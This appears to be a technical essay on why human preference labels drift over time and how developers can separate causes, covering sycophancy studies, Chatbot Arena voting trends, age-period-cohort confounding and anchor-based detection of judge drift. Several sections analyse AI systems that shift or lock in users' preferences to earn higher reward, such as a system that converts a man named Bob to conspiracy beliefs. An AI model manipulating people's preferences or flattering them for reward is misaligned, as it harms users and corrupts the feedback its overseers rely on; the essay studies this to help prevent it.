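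For matters of taste such as slang, it is usually reasonable for developers to follow current preferences, because little is lost if the taste soon changes back. When an answer could seriously harm someone, developers have more reason to wait for evidence that a change will last and that people endorse it on reflection.

### Recency weighting and its overreactions

Recency weighting suits exogenous drift because the old labels were right when raters gave them and lose relevance gradually.

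How quickly to discount old labels depends on how long changes in opinion last. Suppose labels arrive at a constant rate and lose half their weight after a fixed period, the half-life. In one case, opinion has been moving steadily by 2.4 points a year. In the other, a scandal moves opinion by 10 points for a month, and the developer trains the model just before opinion returns to normal.

| Half-life | Lag behind the steady change | Error from the passing event |
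|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 points | 5.0 points |
| One year | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |

With a one-month half-life, the model follows the steady change closely but absorbs half the effect of the scandal. With a one-year half-life, it is largely unaffected by the scandal but falls further behind the steady change. Since most opinions move slowly and most individual changes don't last, a long half-life is the safer default. The developer can shorten it for topics where repeated surveys show a sustained change.

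Some changes last for years and then reverse. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports that American attitudes became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, more conservative again around 2000, and then gradually more liberal up to 2022. A developer should therefore keep the old labels even after reducing their weight, in case opinion moves back.

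Fresh sampling measures current preferences directly, but a temporary shift can distort it even more. If the developer had collected the whole sample during the month of the scandal, the estimate would be off by the full 10 points. Spreading collection over several months reduces this error, and asking the contested questions again later shows whether the change has lasted.

The sample should include new people as well as new labels. A panel of Americans recruited in 1972 and questioned again in 2019 would have shown almost no change in support for banning communist books, even though public support fell by about 17 points over that period.

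## Preference change caused by earlier models

When public taste changes, a developer can follow it by giving recent labels more weight. This is risky if the developer's own assistant caused the change. After years of using assistants that flatter them, people might find candid answers cold, and a model trained on their new labels would flatter them more.

### The missing comparison

Model-induced preference change is the difference between how people judge a pair and how the same people would judge it, on the same date and under the same guidelines, if they had not used earlier models. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence similarly. A system influences people if their preferences develop differently while it is acting than they would have if it had done nothing.

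Let $p_1$ be the share of people who preferred a detailed answer before an assistant was launched, $p_2$ the share who prefer it now, and $p_2^0$ the share who would prefer it now if nobody had used the assistant. If the raters, pairs and guidelines stay the same, then

$$p_2-p_1=\underbrace{(p_2^0-p_1)}_{\text{exogenous}}+\underbrace{(p_2-p_2^0)}_{\text{model-induced}}$$

A time trend measures only the total change in preference. If support for the detailed answer rises from 50% to 60%, the assistant may have contributed nothing or all ten points. It may also have added 15 points while other influences took away five. Collecting more labels would measure the total change more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of that change the assistant caused.

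The date is also a poor substitute for a measure of people's exposure to earlier models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that the average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly with calendar time (correlation 0.99). Anything else that grew steadily over those months would explain a trend in preferences equally well. Comparing heavy users with light ones doesn't solve the problem, because people who already like detailed answers may use assistants more.

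The comparison also depends on what people would have done instead, such as using no AI, using a different assistant or asking a friend. Experiments use different baselines, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

### Rising expectations

People who get used to strong answers may be disappointed by average ones. Chen and colleagues tested a short-term version of this idea on Arena, a site that chooses which models each voter sees. They used 916,214 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, and checked whether voters who had just seen a stronger model were more likely to reject both answers in the next comparison. For every 100 extra rating points in the better of the two previous models, the rejection rate fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, the rate fell by 0.25 points, so voters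 became slightly more lenient.

A single strong answer therefore doesn't seem to make people harsher, but expectations could still rise slowly. In months when the models on the site were 100 rating points stronger on average, voters rejected unchanged pairs about 7.3 percentage points more often. If exposure caused all of that increase, and each voter's standard reflected their last 100 comparisons equally, seeing one model 100 points stronger would raise the rejection rate by only about 0.07 percentage points. That is roughly the upper end of the test's 95% confidence interval, so the test can't rule out standards that form over a hundred comparisons or more. Chen and colleagues also had no record of the AI that voters used elsewhere.

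Voters can raise their standards without changing which answer they prefer. During 2024, Arena's voters increasingly rejected both answers when comparing the same models, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. If exposure to earlier models raised voters' standards, it mainly affected absolute verdicts such as "both are bad", not the choices used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

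Complaints are weaker evidence that users' standards have risen. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025) found explicit signs of violated expectations in 2.23% of user comments, including 187 along the lines of "Used to work better". Average sentiment also fell slightly after OpenAI released GPT-5. But the product changed at the same time, so the comments can't show whether users' standards had risen or they disliked the new model.

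### Familiarity with a model's style

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic or neutral AI gradually felt more understood by it, and this feeling started higher and rose faster among those with the sycophantic AI.

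The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so people were responding differently to the same style, not to an AI that had learned about them. Their mood after the conversations didn't improve over time, so they weren't just becoming more positive about everything.

The sycophantic AI also affected how people felt about others. By the end, people's preference for seeking advice from friends and family rather than the AI was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with real-world social interactions was 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

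*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had first wanted a human. Participants said which they would prefer to talk to, and were then randomly assigned to a human or an AI for a five-minute text conversation. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences moved toward AI and away from humans only when the conversations became personal.

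These results concern people's choice between AI and other people, not between two AI answers. The same effect could still alter a preference dataset by changing who supplies the feedback. If personal conversations with a model lead some people to use it more often, those people will cast more votes and give more thumbs-up ratings, and the developer will see rater turnover that the model helped to cause.

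In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Some used a personalized model and others an ordinary one. Several changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalization. But everyone used a model, so comparing the groups doesn't show what would have happened without one.

How long such effects last also matters. A developer could use two designs from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) to find out whether a taste for a model's style fades when people stop using the model. In one, people had a single session with an AI and answered follow-up questions after four weeks without AI conversations. In the other, people talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks.

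To learn how familiarity affects preference labels, researchers would have to vary people's exposure and then have everyone choose between the same AI answers. Ibrahim and colleagues varied exposure in one sample and measured choice in another. In the second sample, 500 people each talked briefly to all three kinds of AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. This shows that flattery is popular, but not whether earlier flattery made it so. Offering the same choice after three weeks of assigned use would test that, although reliably detecting a five-point difference would require about 1,600 people per group.

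### Persuasion on substance

A model can also change what people believe about a subject. If an assistant has convinced someone that a diet is dangerous, that person will probably reject an answer that recommends it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more extreme in their political views and less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

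Their own results were more mixed. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than those who talked to a neutral AI, and no less willing to take that person's perspective. After three weeks in the main experiment, people who used the sycophantic AI and people who used the neutral one were equally open to being wrong.

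Even a clear change of opinion might not change the labels much, because few pairs depend on the labeler's opinions and a person with stronger political views may still want balanced answers from an assistant. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested whether a change in opinion affected people's choices between answers. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to conversations on a topic and then having them judge pairs about that topic and about unrelated ones.

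Persuasion can also make labels more accurate. If an assistant teaches a rater why a piece of code is insecure, the rater may start to reject similar code.

### Raters who use AI while labeling

Raters can pass on a model's judgments without changing their own preferences. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers. The workers marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, and five people labeled each excerpt. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw a language model's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the form.

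In the main dataset, a majority of the unassisted workers applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The suggestions didn't save time, and workers who had them passed the comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't.

The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Workers found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data when they labeled without help, and 19 when they had GPT-4's text suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though its suggestions were the same in both comparisons. If raters used AI to label a test set, a reward model with biases similar to that AI's could look more accurate in the same way.

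Choosing between two answers is a different task, and raters might rely on suggestions less. But if they do follow them, the effect could be large. Suppose raters choose the concise answer 60% of the time on their own, while a tool recommends it in 20% of pairs. If they copy the tool on half the pairs, the concise answer wins only

$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 20\%=40\%$$

of the time. If raters' own choices are independent of each other and of the tool's, agreement between two raters who use the tool rises from 52% to 60%, so an ordinary quality check would show an improvement.

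A developer who gives raters a tool that offers suggestions can measure its effect by hiding the suggestions on a random half of the pairs. If raters use outside tools without permission, the developer can have some pairs judged again under supervision. Relabeling without assistance suits this problem because the raters still have their own preferences.

### A reward function that changes with the system's actions

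Reinforcement learning usually assumes a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's "cognitive state". This includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an outcome. The system's action $a_t$ can change both the outside world $s$ and the person:

$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1})\sim\mathcal{T}(\,\cdot\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

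They call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The same action can have several scores, one for each cognitive state $\theta$ the person might be in. A developer can treat $\theta$ as part of the state, but still has to decide which score the system should maximize.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man named Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him a skeptic or turns him back into one. As a skeptic, Bob gives a score of −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to being left alone. As a believer, he gives 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone. If he starts as a skeptic, the possible two-step plans have these total scores:

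| Plan | Scored by Bob's initial view | Scored by his view at each step | Scored by his final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Do nothing, then show | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Show, then do nothing | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Show twice | −200 | 0 | 200 |

A system scored by Bob's final view gets 200 points for converting him and 20 for leaving him alone. Converting him pays off because it changes the view used to score the system. Scoring each step by his view at the time removes this incentive over two steps, but not over three. Showing him the theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

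Scoring by Bob's initial view protects him because he started as a skeptic. Suppose instead that he believed the theories when the developer recorded his preferences, and a friend changes his mind after the first step. The system still gives 100 points to showing him the theories and −100 to leaving him alone, so it shows them again and he goes back to believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Collecting new labels may not help, because by then Bob wants the theories again.

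Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can also lead it to change them in ways they later regret. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him unhappy.

### How retraining can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles scoring by the final view, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If a confident or flattering passage wins a rater over, the label comes from someone the answer has already influenced. The comparison is loose, since it treats each word as a step that might change the rater's preferences.

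Retraining between rounds can reward influence on users' preferences even if no model plans ahead. Suppose 55% of users prefer detailed answers, the policy learns to write only those, and using it raises support for them by five points per round. After three rounds, 70% prefer detailed answers. If support had started at 45%, the policy would have learned to write concise answers, and support for detailed ones would have fallen to 30%. The initial ten-point difference grows to 40 points, and in both cases each new batch of labels seems to confirm that the previous model was right.

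When earlier models have changed people's preferences, the newest labels partly measure the policy's own effect, so retraining on them can reinforce that effect. Under exogenous drift, the newest labels follow a change that the policy doesn't control.

Changing how far ahead a model is trained to optimize doesn't reliably solve the problem. After the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A longer horizon can expose delayed harms, as when clickbait attracts users at first but later makes them distrust the site. But it can also make influence more rewarding, as it did with Bob on the third step. Carroll and colleagues also show that a short-sighted recommender system can end up behaving like one that plans ahead if its developer repeatedly retrains it to maximize a long-term measure, such as total viewing time per session, and its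 predictions are accurate enough.

### Remedies and their objections

A developer could estimate $p_2^0$ by collecting labels from people who have rarely used AI. This is close to an objective that Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts, which scores each step by the preferences people would have had by then without the system. Using these labels lets the developer follow exogenous drift without the model's own influence. But people who avoid assistants may always have had different tastes, and weighting may not fully correct for this. They may also have read plenty of AI-written text. The method also discards anything useful that people learned from earlier models.

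Labels collected before a model was deployed can't reflect its influence. The developer can have current raters judge the same pairs again to measure how far preferences have moved in total, but not how much of that movement the model caused. Training mainly on the old labels, like scoring by initial preferences, can hold people to tastes they have abandoned for good reasons. The old pairs also provide little information about kinds of answers that earlier policies never wrote.

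The most direct way to measure a model's influence on people's preferences is to randomize exposure. The developer randomly assigns people to use different models, or none, for several weeks and then has everyone judge the same pairs. If 60% of one group and 54% of another prefer the detailed answer, the six-point gap is due to the difference in exposure, apart from sampling error. Chen and colleagues propose such an experiment, with a delayed follow-up to see how long the effect lasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI users, suggests following the same people for six to 12 months. That would be more informative than a single survey, but without random assignment it would still show only a time trend.

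An experiment lasting weeks may miss effects that build up over years. Most participants will already have used assistants, so the experiment measures the effect of additional exposure. Assigning people to a model that may harm them, such as one that makes their friendships less satisfying, also raises an ethical objection. Even a precise estimate doesn't show whether the change left people better or worse off.

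The developer can also penalize influence during training by maximizing

$$\text{reward}-\lambda\,D$$

where $D$ measures how far the system moves people's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. In the two-step example scored by Bob's final view, the penalty for converting him would have to exceed 180 points to make doing nothing the better plan. Calculating $D$ requires a prediction of how people would have changed without the system, which may be wrong. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict version that allows no influence at all, but in most of their examples it permits only doing nothing.

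They also propose a less restrictive rule. The system may influence a person only if, under every view they could come to hold, they would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. For example, someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher might think either career was better than staying stuck, whichever they chose. The system could then encourage either one. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing, because the skeptic and the believer disagree.

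Another of their examples shows why no such formula can be enough. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is active she welcomes the nudges and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, even though many people would accept the trainer's nudges but object to Bob's conversion. To treat them differently, the developer has to consider how each change came about, including whether the system informed the person or misled them.

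## Telling the causes apart

An analyst can rule out a cause by holding fixed whatever it changes. If raters judge the same pairs in two rounds, a shift in the policy's outputs can't explain a difference between the rounds. Using the same raters in both rounds rules out turnover, and keeping the same guidelines rules out a guideline revision.

| Design | Causes still open |
|---|---|
| New pairs, current team, current guidelines | All six |
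| Same pairs, current team, same guidelines | Turnover, within-rater drift, exogenous drift, model-induced change |
| New pairs, same raters, same guidelines | Output shift, within-rater drift, exogenous drift, model-induced change |
| Same pairs, same raters, same guidelines | Within-rater drift, exogenous drift, model-induced change |
| Same pairs and date, guideline version assigned at random | Guideline revision |
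| Same pairs and date, exposure to models assigned at random | Model-induced change |

Here "within-rater drift" covers only changes that come from doing the task, such as learning and fatigue.

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of pairs in one round and 45% in the next, after the policy, the guidelines and several raters all changed at once. The developer has kept 1,000 pairs from the first round. When the current team judges these pairs under the new guidelines, the longer answer wins 50%, so 5 of the 15 points come from the new pairs. When the same team judges them under the old guidelines, it wins 54%, so the revised guidelines account for another 4 points. Raters who worked on both rounds choose it 57% of the time under the old guidelines, compared with 60% in the first round. If the raters who left had judged like those who stayed, turnover accounts for 3 points, and the last 3 come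 from returning raters who now judge differently. The split can depend on the order in which the developer makes these comparisons, as it does when separating a change in the mix of raters from changes within groups.

Small remainders are hard to measure because raters are inconsistent even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who judged identical stored pairs again after three days failed to repeat about a third of their choices. If 32% of choices switch, the standard error of the net change over 1,000 repeats is $\sqrt{0.32/1000}$, or 1.8 points, so the 3-point remainder is less than twice its standard error. Using different raters in each round would raise the standard error to about 2.2 points. Following the same people therefore improves precision only modestly, and its main advantage is that it rules out turnover.

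### Start date, tenure and calendar date

The raters who stayed also gained experience between the rounds. Comparing raters who have different tenures on the same day can't separate the effect of experience from that of the date, because those raters also started at different times. A rater's tenure is always the calendar date minus the start date, so the three can't vary independently. Social scientists call this the age-period-cohort problem, because a person's age is likewise the current year minus the year of birth.

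Suppose that three cohorts judge the same pairs under the same guidelines, and these are the rates at which they choose the shorter answer:

| Started in | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| February | | 52% | 55% |
| March | | | 54% |

At least three explanations fit every figure exactly. The numbers below are percentage points per month.

| Explanation | Tenure | Calendar date | Start date |
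|---|---|---|---|
| Experience changes raters, and each month's recruits like short answers more | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| Everyone's taste is moving, and experience adds to it | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Everyone's taste is moving faster, but each month's recruits like short answers less | 0 | +3 | −1 |

A developer who believed the first explanation would have no reason to think the public had changed, while one who believed the third would expect users' tastes to move by 9 points in three months. More labels would make the same six figures more precise without showing which explanation is right. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* makes the same point about psychological research, where the problem remains even if researchers follow several cohorts over time or observe the whole population.

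The algebra is short. Let $a$ be tenure, $t$ the date and $s$ the start date, with monthly effects $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Since $a-t+s=0$, any number $\nu$ can be added to two of the effects and subtracted from the third without changing the prediction:

$$(\alpha+\nu)a+(\beta-\nu)t+(\gamma+\nu)s=\alpha a+\beta t+\gamma s$$

Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives an example from American politics. Suppose people become 1 point more Democratic with every calendar year and 1 point more Republican with every year of age, and each birth year is 1 point more Republican than the one before. The three trends cancel, so no survey could detect them. Gelman finds this combination politically implausible, which is a reason to reject it, but one based on knowledge of politics rather than on survey data.

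### What breaks the tie

The data do reveal some combinations of the three effects. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) points out that following one cohort over time measures $\alpha+\beta$, and comparing cohorts on a single date measures $\alpha-\gamma$. In the example, these are 3 points and 1 point. The trend in new raters' first labels measures $\beta+\gamma$, which is 2 points.

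Departures from a straight line are also identifiable. If every cohort had jumped by 8 points in the same week, steady trends in tenure and start date couldn't have caused it. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) attributes the whole problem to the linear parts and notes that infinitely many solutions fit the data identically. The sudden effect of a news event is therefore easier to detect than a slow change in taste.

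Some statistical software still returns a single answer because the model contains a hidden assumption. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) warns that a common type of multilevel model can pull the linear cohort trend toward zero. If such a model were applied to raters, its results would tend to favor the second explanation whether or not successive groups of recruits were alike.

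Fosse and Winship recommend stating weaker assumptions openly and working out the range of answers they allow. In the example, a developer might assume that none of the effects makes raters like short answers less. The date effect $\beta$ then can't exceed 2 points a month, because $\beta+\gamma=2$ and $\gamma$ can't be negative. This rules out the third explanation but leaves the first two possible.

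A better measure of experience can narrow the range further. Experience may depend more on how many pairs a rater has judged than on how many weeks have passed. Two raters who started on the same day may have judged 200 and 5,000 pairs, so the start date and the current date don't determine the number of pairs. Comparing these raters would separate the effect of experience from the effect of the date if the number of pairs captured the whole effect of experience and the busier rater didn't differ in other ways. Assigning workloads at random would address the problem of other differences between raters.

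A developer can also recruit a large group at once and randomly assign its members to start in January, February or March. The three cohorts would be alike on average when recruited, so a trend in their first labels would show how time had affected people who hadn't yet started the task. If those first labels were 50%, 52% and 54%, the second explanation would be right.

### Unchanged models on Chatbot Arena

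Chen and colleagues used a similar strategy on a much larger scale. They analyzed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in each pair were fixed versions, such as a dated release of GPT-4 or an open model with published weights. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad.

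Chen and colleagues estimated the trend with

$$\text{BothBad}_{ipt}=\mu_p+b\,\text{Months}_t+\varepsilon_{ipt}$$

where $i$ is a vote on pair $p$ at time $t$. Each pair has its own baseline $\mu_p$, so $b$ reflects changes in the verdicts on the same two models and not the arrival of better ones. Voters wrote their own prompts, however, so the answers weren't identical from vote to vote.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Treating votes in the same week as unrelated would have given a misleadingly low standard error of 0.07, because a news event or a change to the site can affect everyone voting that week. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

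Across the whole site, "Both are bad" rose only from 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, although a typical model from the later month would have been expected to score 78% against one from the earlier month. Better answers and harsher judgments nearly canceled out, so a developer who looked only at the raw rate could have concluded that neither the models nor the voters had changed.

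### Absolute and relative judgments

A vote for the better answer is a relative judgment, while "both are bad" is an absolute one. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and $r$ the lowest quality the voter will accept. In Chen and colleagues' model, the voter rejects both answers when

$$\max(q_a,q_b)<r$$

If two answers have qualities 5 and 6, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the second. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both but still thinks the second is better.

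This matches the votes from 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, or about 14 points over the 7.4 months. The estimated trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, and the 95% interval for its change over the whole period runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points. The share of ties hardly changed, so the additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers.

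The relative judgments were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and models, and then partly recovered. Some tastes may also have changed in 2024 despite the flat trend. For example, if voters had come to prefer shorter answers, and the stronger model wrote the shorter answer about half the time, its overall share might not have moved.

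An absolute shift can also affect a relative score if a developer counts rejections, like ties, as half wins. Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" votes this way in their ratings. If the stronger model keeps winning two thirds of decisive votes while the share of decisive votes falls from 65% to 50%, the score gap shrinks from 0.44 to 0.34 points.

### Harder prompts, altered models and a new interface

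Voters could have rejected more answers without becoming stricter if they asked harder questions, companies changed how they ran the models, or the website changed. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility.

| Possible explanation | Test | Rise in "both are bad," points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Controls for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts in conversations of one turn | 1.30 |
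| Changes in running the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Changes in running the models | Only models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
| New interface | Trend within periods between 11 major changes | 2.61 |
| New interface | Trend within periods between all 56 changes | 1.03 |

The rise appeared in all 28 versions of the analysis and was statistically significant in 27. The exception was a test on prompts that recurred often, which gave a similar estimate of 1.61 but had few votes and a standard error of 0.96. The rise also appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

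The prompt controls explain little of the variation in votes, so prompts could have become harder in ways the controls missed. Chen and colleagues calculated that, for the missing features to account for the whole trend, a complete set of prompt features would have to explain about 12 times as much of the variation as the measured ones do. This assumes that the missing features are related to time in the same way as the measured ones. Prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, though they could account for part of it.

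The evidence that the models themselves stayed the same is weaker. Only 8 of the 40 models with enough data passed the test for stable answer length. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4 became about 4% shorter each month, while those from Llama 3 70B became about 6% longer, even after controls for the opponent, prompt length and whether the prompt was in English. A model's answers can change even when its weights don't, because a company can change the system prompt or the limit on output. The smallest estimate of the rise, 0.97 points a month, came from dated models with stable answer lengths. Some of the 1.71-point rise may therefore reflect changes in the answers, although the models behind the smaller estimate also differ from the others in age and strength.

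### Returning voters and newcomers

If turnover alone had caused the rise, individual voters wouldn't have become harsher. But when Chen and colleagues compared each voter identifier only with itself, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 identifiers active for at least a month. In a much smaller set of cases where the same identifier judged the same two models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68.

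Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards. Among first recorded votes, the share was 1.25 points higher for each month later that the voter arrived. If those really were first votes, experience on Arena can't have caused this, but use of other AI systems could have. The people who discovered the site in 2024 might also have been more demanding from the start.

These two figures are the sums a developer would get from a rating team. Ignoring differences between the samples, $\alpha+\beta=1.90$ and $\beta+\gamma=1.25$. If none of the three effects made voters more lenient, the calendar date contributed between 0 and 1.25 points a month, tenure between 0.65 and 1.90, and start date between 0 and 1.25. The data alone are therefore consistent with the date having a large effect or none.

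Chen and colleagues could narrow this down by controlling for each voter's number of earlier votes, which reduced the rise within identifiers from 1.90 to 1.50 points. If the number of votes captured the full effect of tenure, $\beta$ would be 1.50 and $\gamma$ would be −0.25, which is close enough to zero to be sampling error. New and returning voters would then have been changing together for reasons outside the site. This is plausible, but people who vote often may differ from those who don't, and the number of votes may miss other effects of tenure.

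The identifiers are also imperfect because LMSYS derived them from network addresses. Several people in one office could share an identifier, so turnover among them could look like one voter changing. A regular voter who moved to a new network would look like a newcomer, which could make newcomers as a group seem more experienced than they were.

The public log contains no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues couldn't check whether voters had raised their thresholds or become better at finding mistakes. They suggest testing voters on answers with known flaws. If voters in a later round catch more planted errors but accept mediocre answers that contain no errors as often as before, they are reading more closely. If they catch the same errors but reject more of the mediocre answers, their threshold has risen. Closer reading gives a developer reason to trust the new labels more, while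 a higher threshold may only mean that the two rounds used different scales.

### Anchor items

Stiennon and colleagues checked for "labeler drift" by repeatedly comparing their supervised baseline with human-written summaries. This held the sources of the summaries constant, but the summaries themselves could change, whereas true anchor items stay the same word for word. The team trained several supervised baselines during the project, so win rates are strictly comparable only between batches that used the same baseline. A steady win rate can also hide changes that cancel out. If raters began to care more about coverage and less about accuracy, the baseline might gain as many votes as it lost.

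They also gave each rater 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool. Shared questions show whether raters agree at one time, while anchors show whether the team's judgments change over time. A developer could reuse some of the shared questions in every round as anchors. If different people judge the anchors each round, the developer needs roughly 800 judgments per round for a 5-point change to reach twice its standard error.

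Anchors have to span the period in which drift might occur. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026), two annotators marked whether they found uses of "rather than" in research papers annoying. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. The annotators gave 76% and 84% of these items the same label again, and few labels moved into or out of the "annoying" category. But one annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying in the main batches and 17.9% in a later set, and reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. The repeated items couldn't measure this change because they reappeared only within the same batch.

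The annotators saw papers from 2019 and 2026 in random order, so growing irritation would have affected both groups. Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that drift is a greater risk to the absolute rates than to the comparison between years. Preference collection can get the same protection by mixing old and new policies' answers within each session.

### Correcting a trend with reference pairs

Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes had risen significantly for 17 of 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they then estimated the monthly changes in this share on pairs of other models and subtracted them from the model's own figures. If a model's share rose from 15% to 25% while the share on fixed pairs of other models rose by 9 points, the corrected rise would be 1 point.

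The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still rose significantly, and one fell significantly. Because the reference pairs never included the model under test, the result shows that most of the change was common to all the models.

A change in the voters, harder prompts or a new website could each have raised rejections for every model, and the correction would remove the effect whichever was the cause. It makes verdicts from different months more comparable but doesn't identify why they changed. Reusing saved prompts and answers would allow a stricter comparison, because the task would stay the same as well.

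Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected figures. The corrected figure shows whether a model has improved against a fixed standard. The uncorrected one shows how satisfied people are now, which matters to a company whose users really have become more demanding.

### Did the system or the judge change?

The same problem occurs when a language model does the judging. If a company uses one to score its assistant's answers and the average score falls, the assistant may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have released a stricter version. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell which happened, using fixed items with human labels.

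In the main setup, the judge scores one of 200 anchors after every five new answers. Li compares the judge's score $y$ with the human score $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and converts the difference to

$$g=\frac{y-h+1}{2}$$

The anchors and their human scores stay fixed, so a change in the average of $g$ must come from the judge, not from a worse assistant.

Li's alarm works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each anchor that the judge has become stricter. If $g_0$ is the average gap at the start and $\lambda_i$ the stake on the $i$th anchor, the gambler's money after $n$ anchors is

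$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(g_0-g_i)\big)$$

The gambler has to choose each stake before seeing the result. If the judge hasn't changed, the gambler's expected total stays at one unit, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. Li runs ten such bets, one in each direction for five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10% however long monitoring lasts. If a stricter judge lowered $g$ by exactly 0.05 on every anchor and the stake were always 1, the gambler would reach 100 units after 95 anchors.

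A separate alarm goes off when the assistant's scores fall. If only that alarm goes off, Li's rule attributes the fall to the assistant. If the anchors' alarm also goes off, either beforehand or within a set number of items afterward, the rule attributes the fall to the judge, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the assistant. Waiting longer allows more time to detect a change in the judge, but it delays any finding that the assistant got worse.

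Li tested this by changing the judge's instructions, telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers. On summaries, where the new instructions lowered the scores more, it was right in all 120. With an artificial shift in the judge's scores, only 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, it wrongly identified the assistant as the cause in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm went off long before the anchors' alarm. A common method that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every item gave false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

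In half of the successful runs, the assistant had deteriorated too, and the rule still counts "judge" as the right verdict. A company would have to correct the judge and test again before it learned that its assistant was also worse.

A developer can apply the same idea to human raters by comparing their current labels on anchor pairs with the original ones. If the labels have changed, the new policy's answers aren't the whole explanation. The comparison wouldn't show whether new raters, fatigue, revised guidelines or different values were responsible, just as Li's anchors can't distinguish a new version of the judge from new instructions to the old version.

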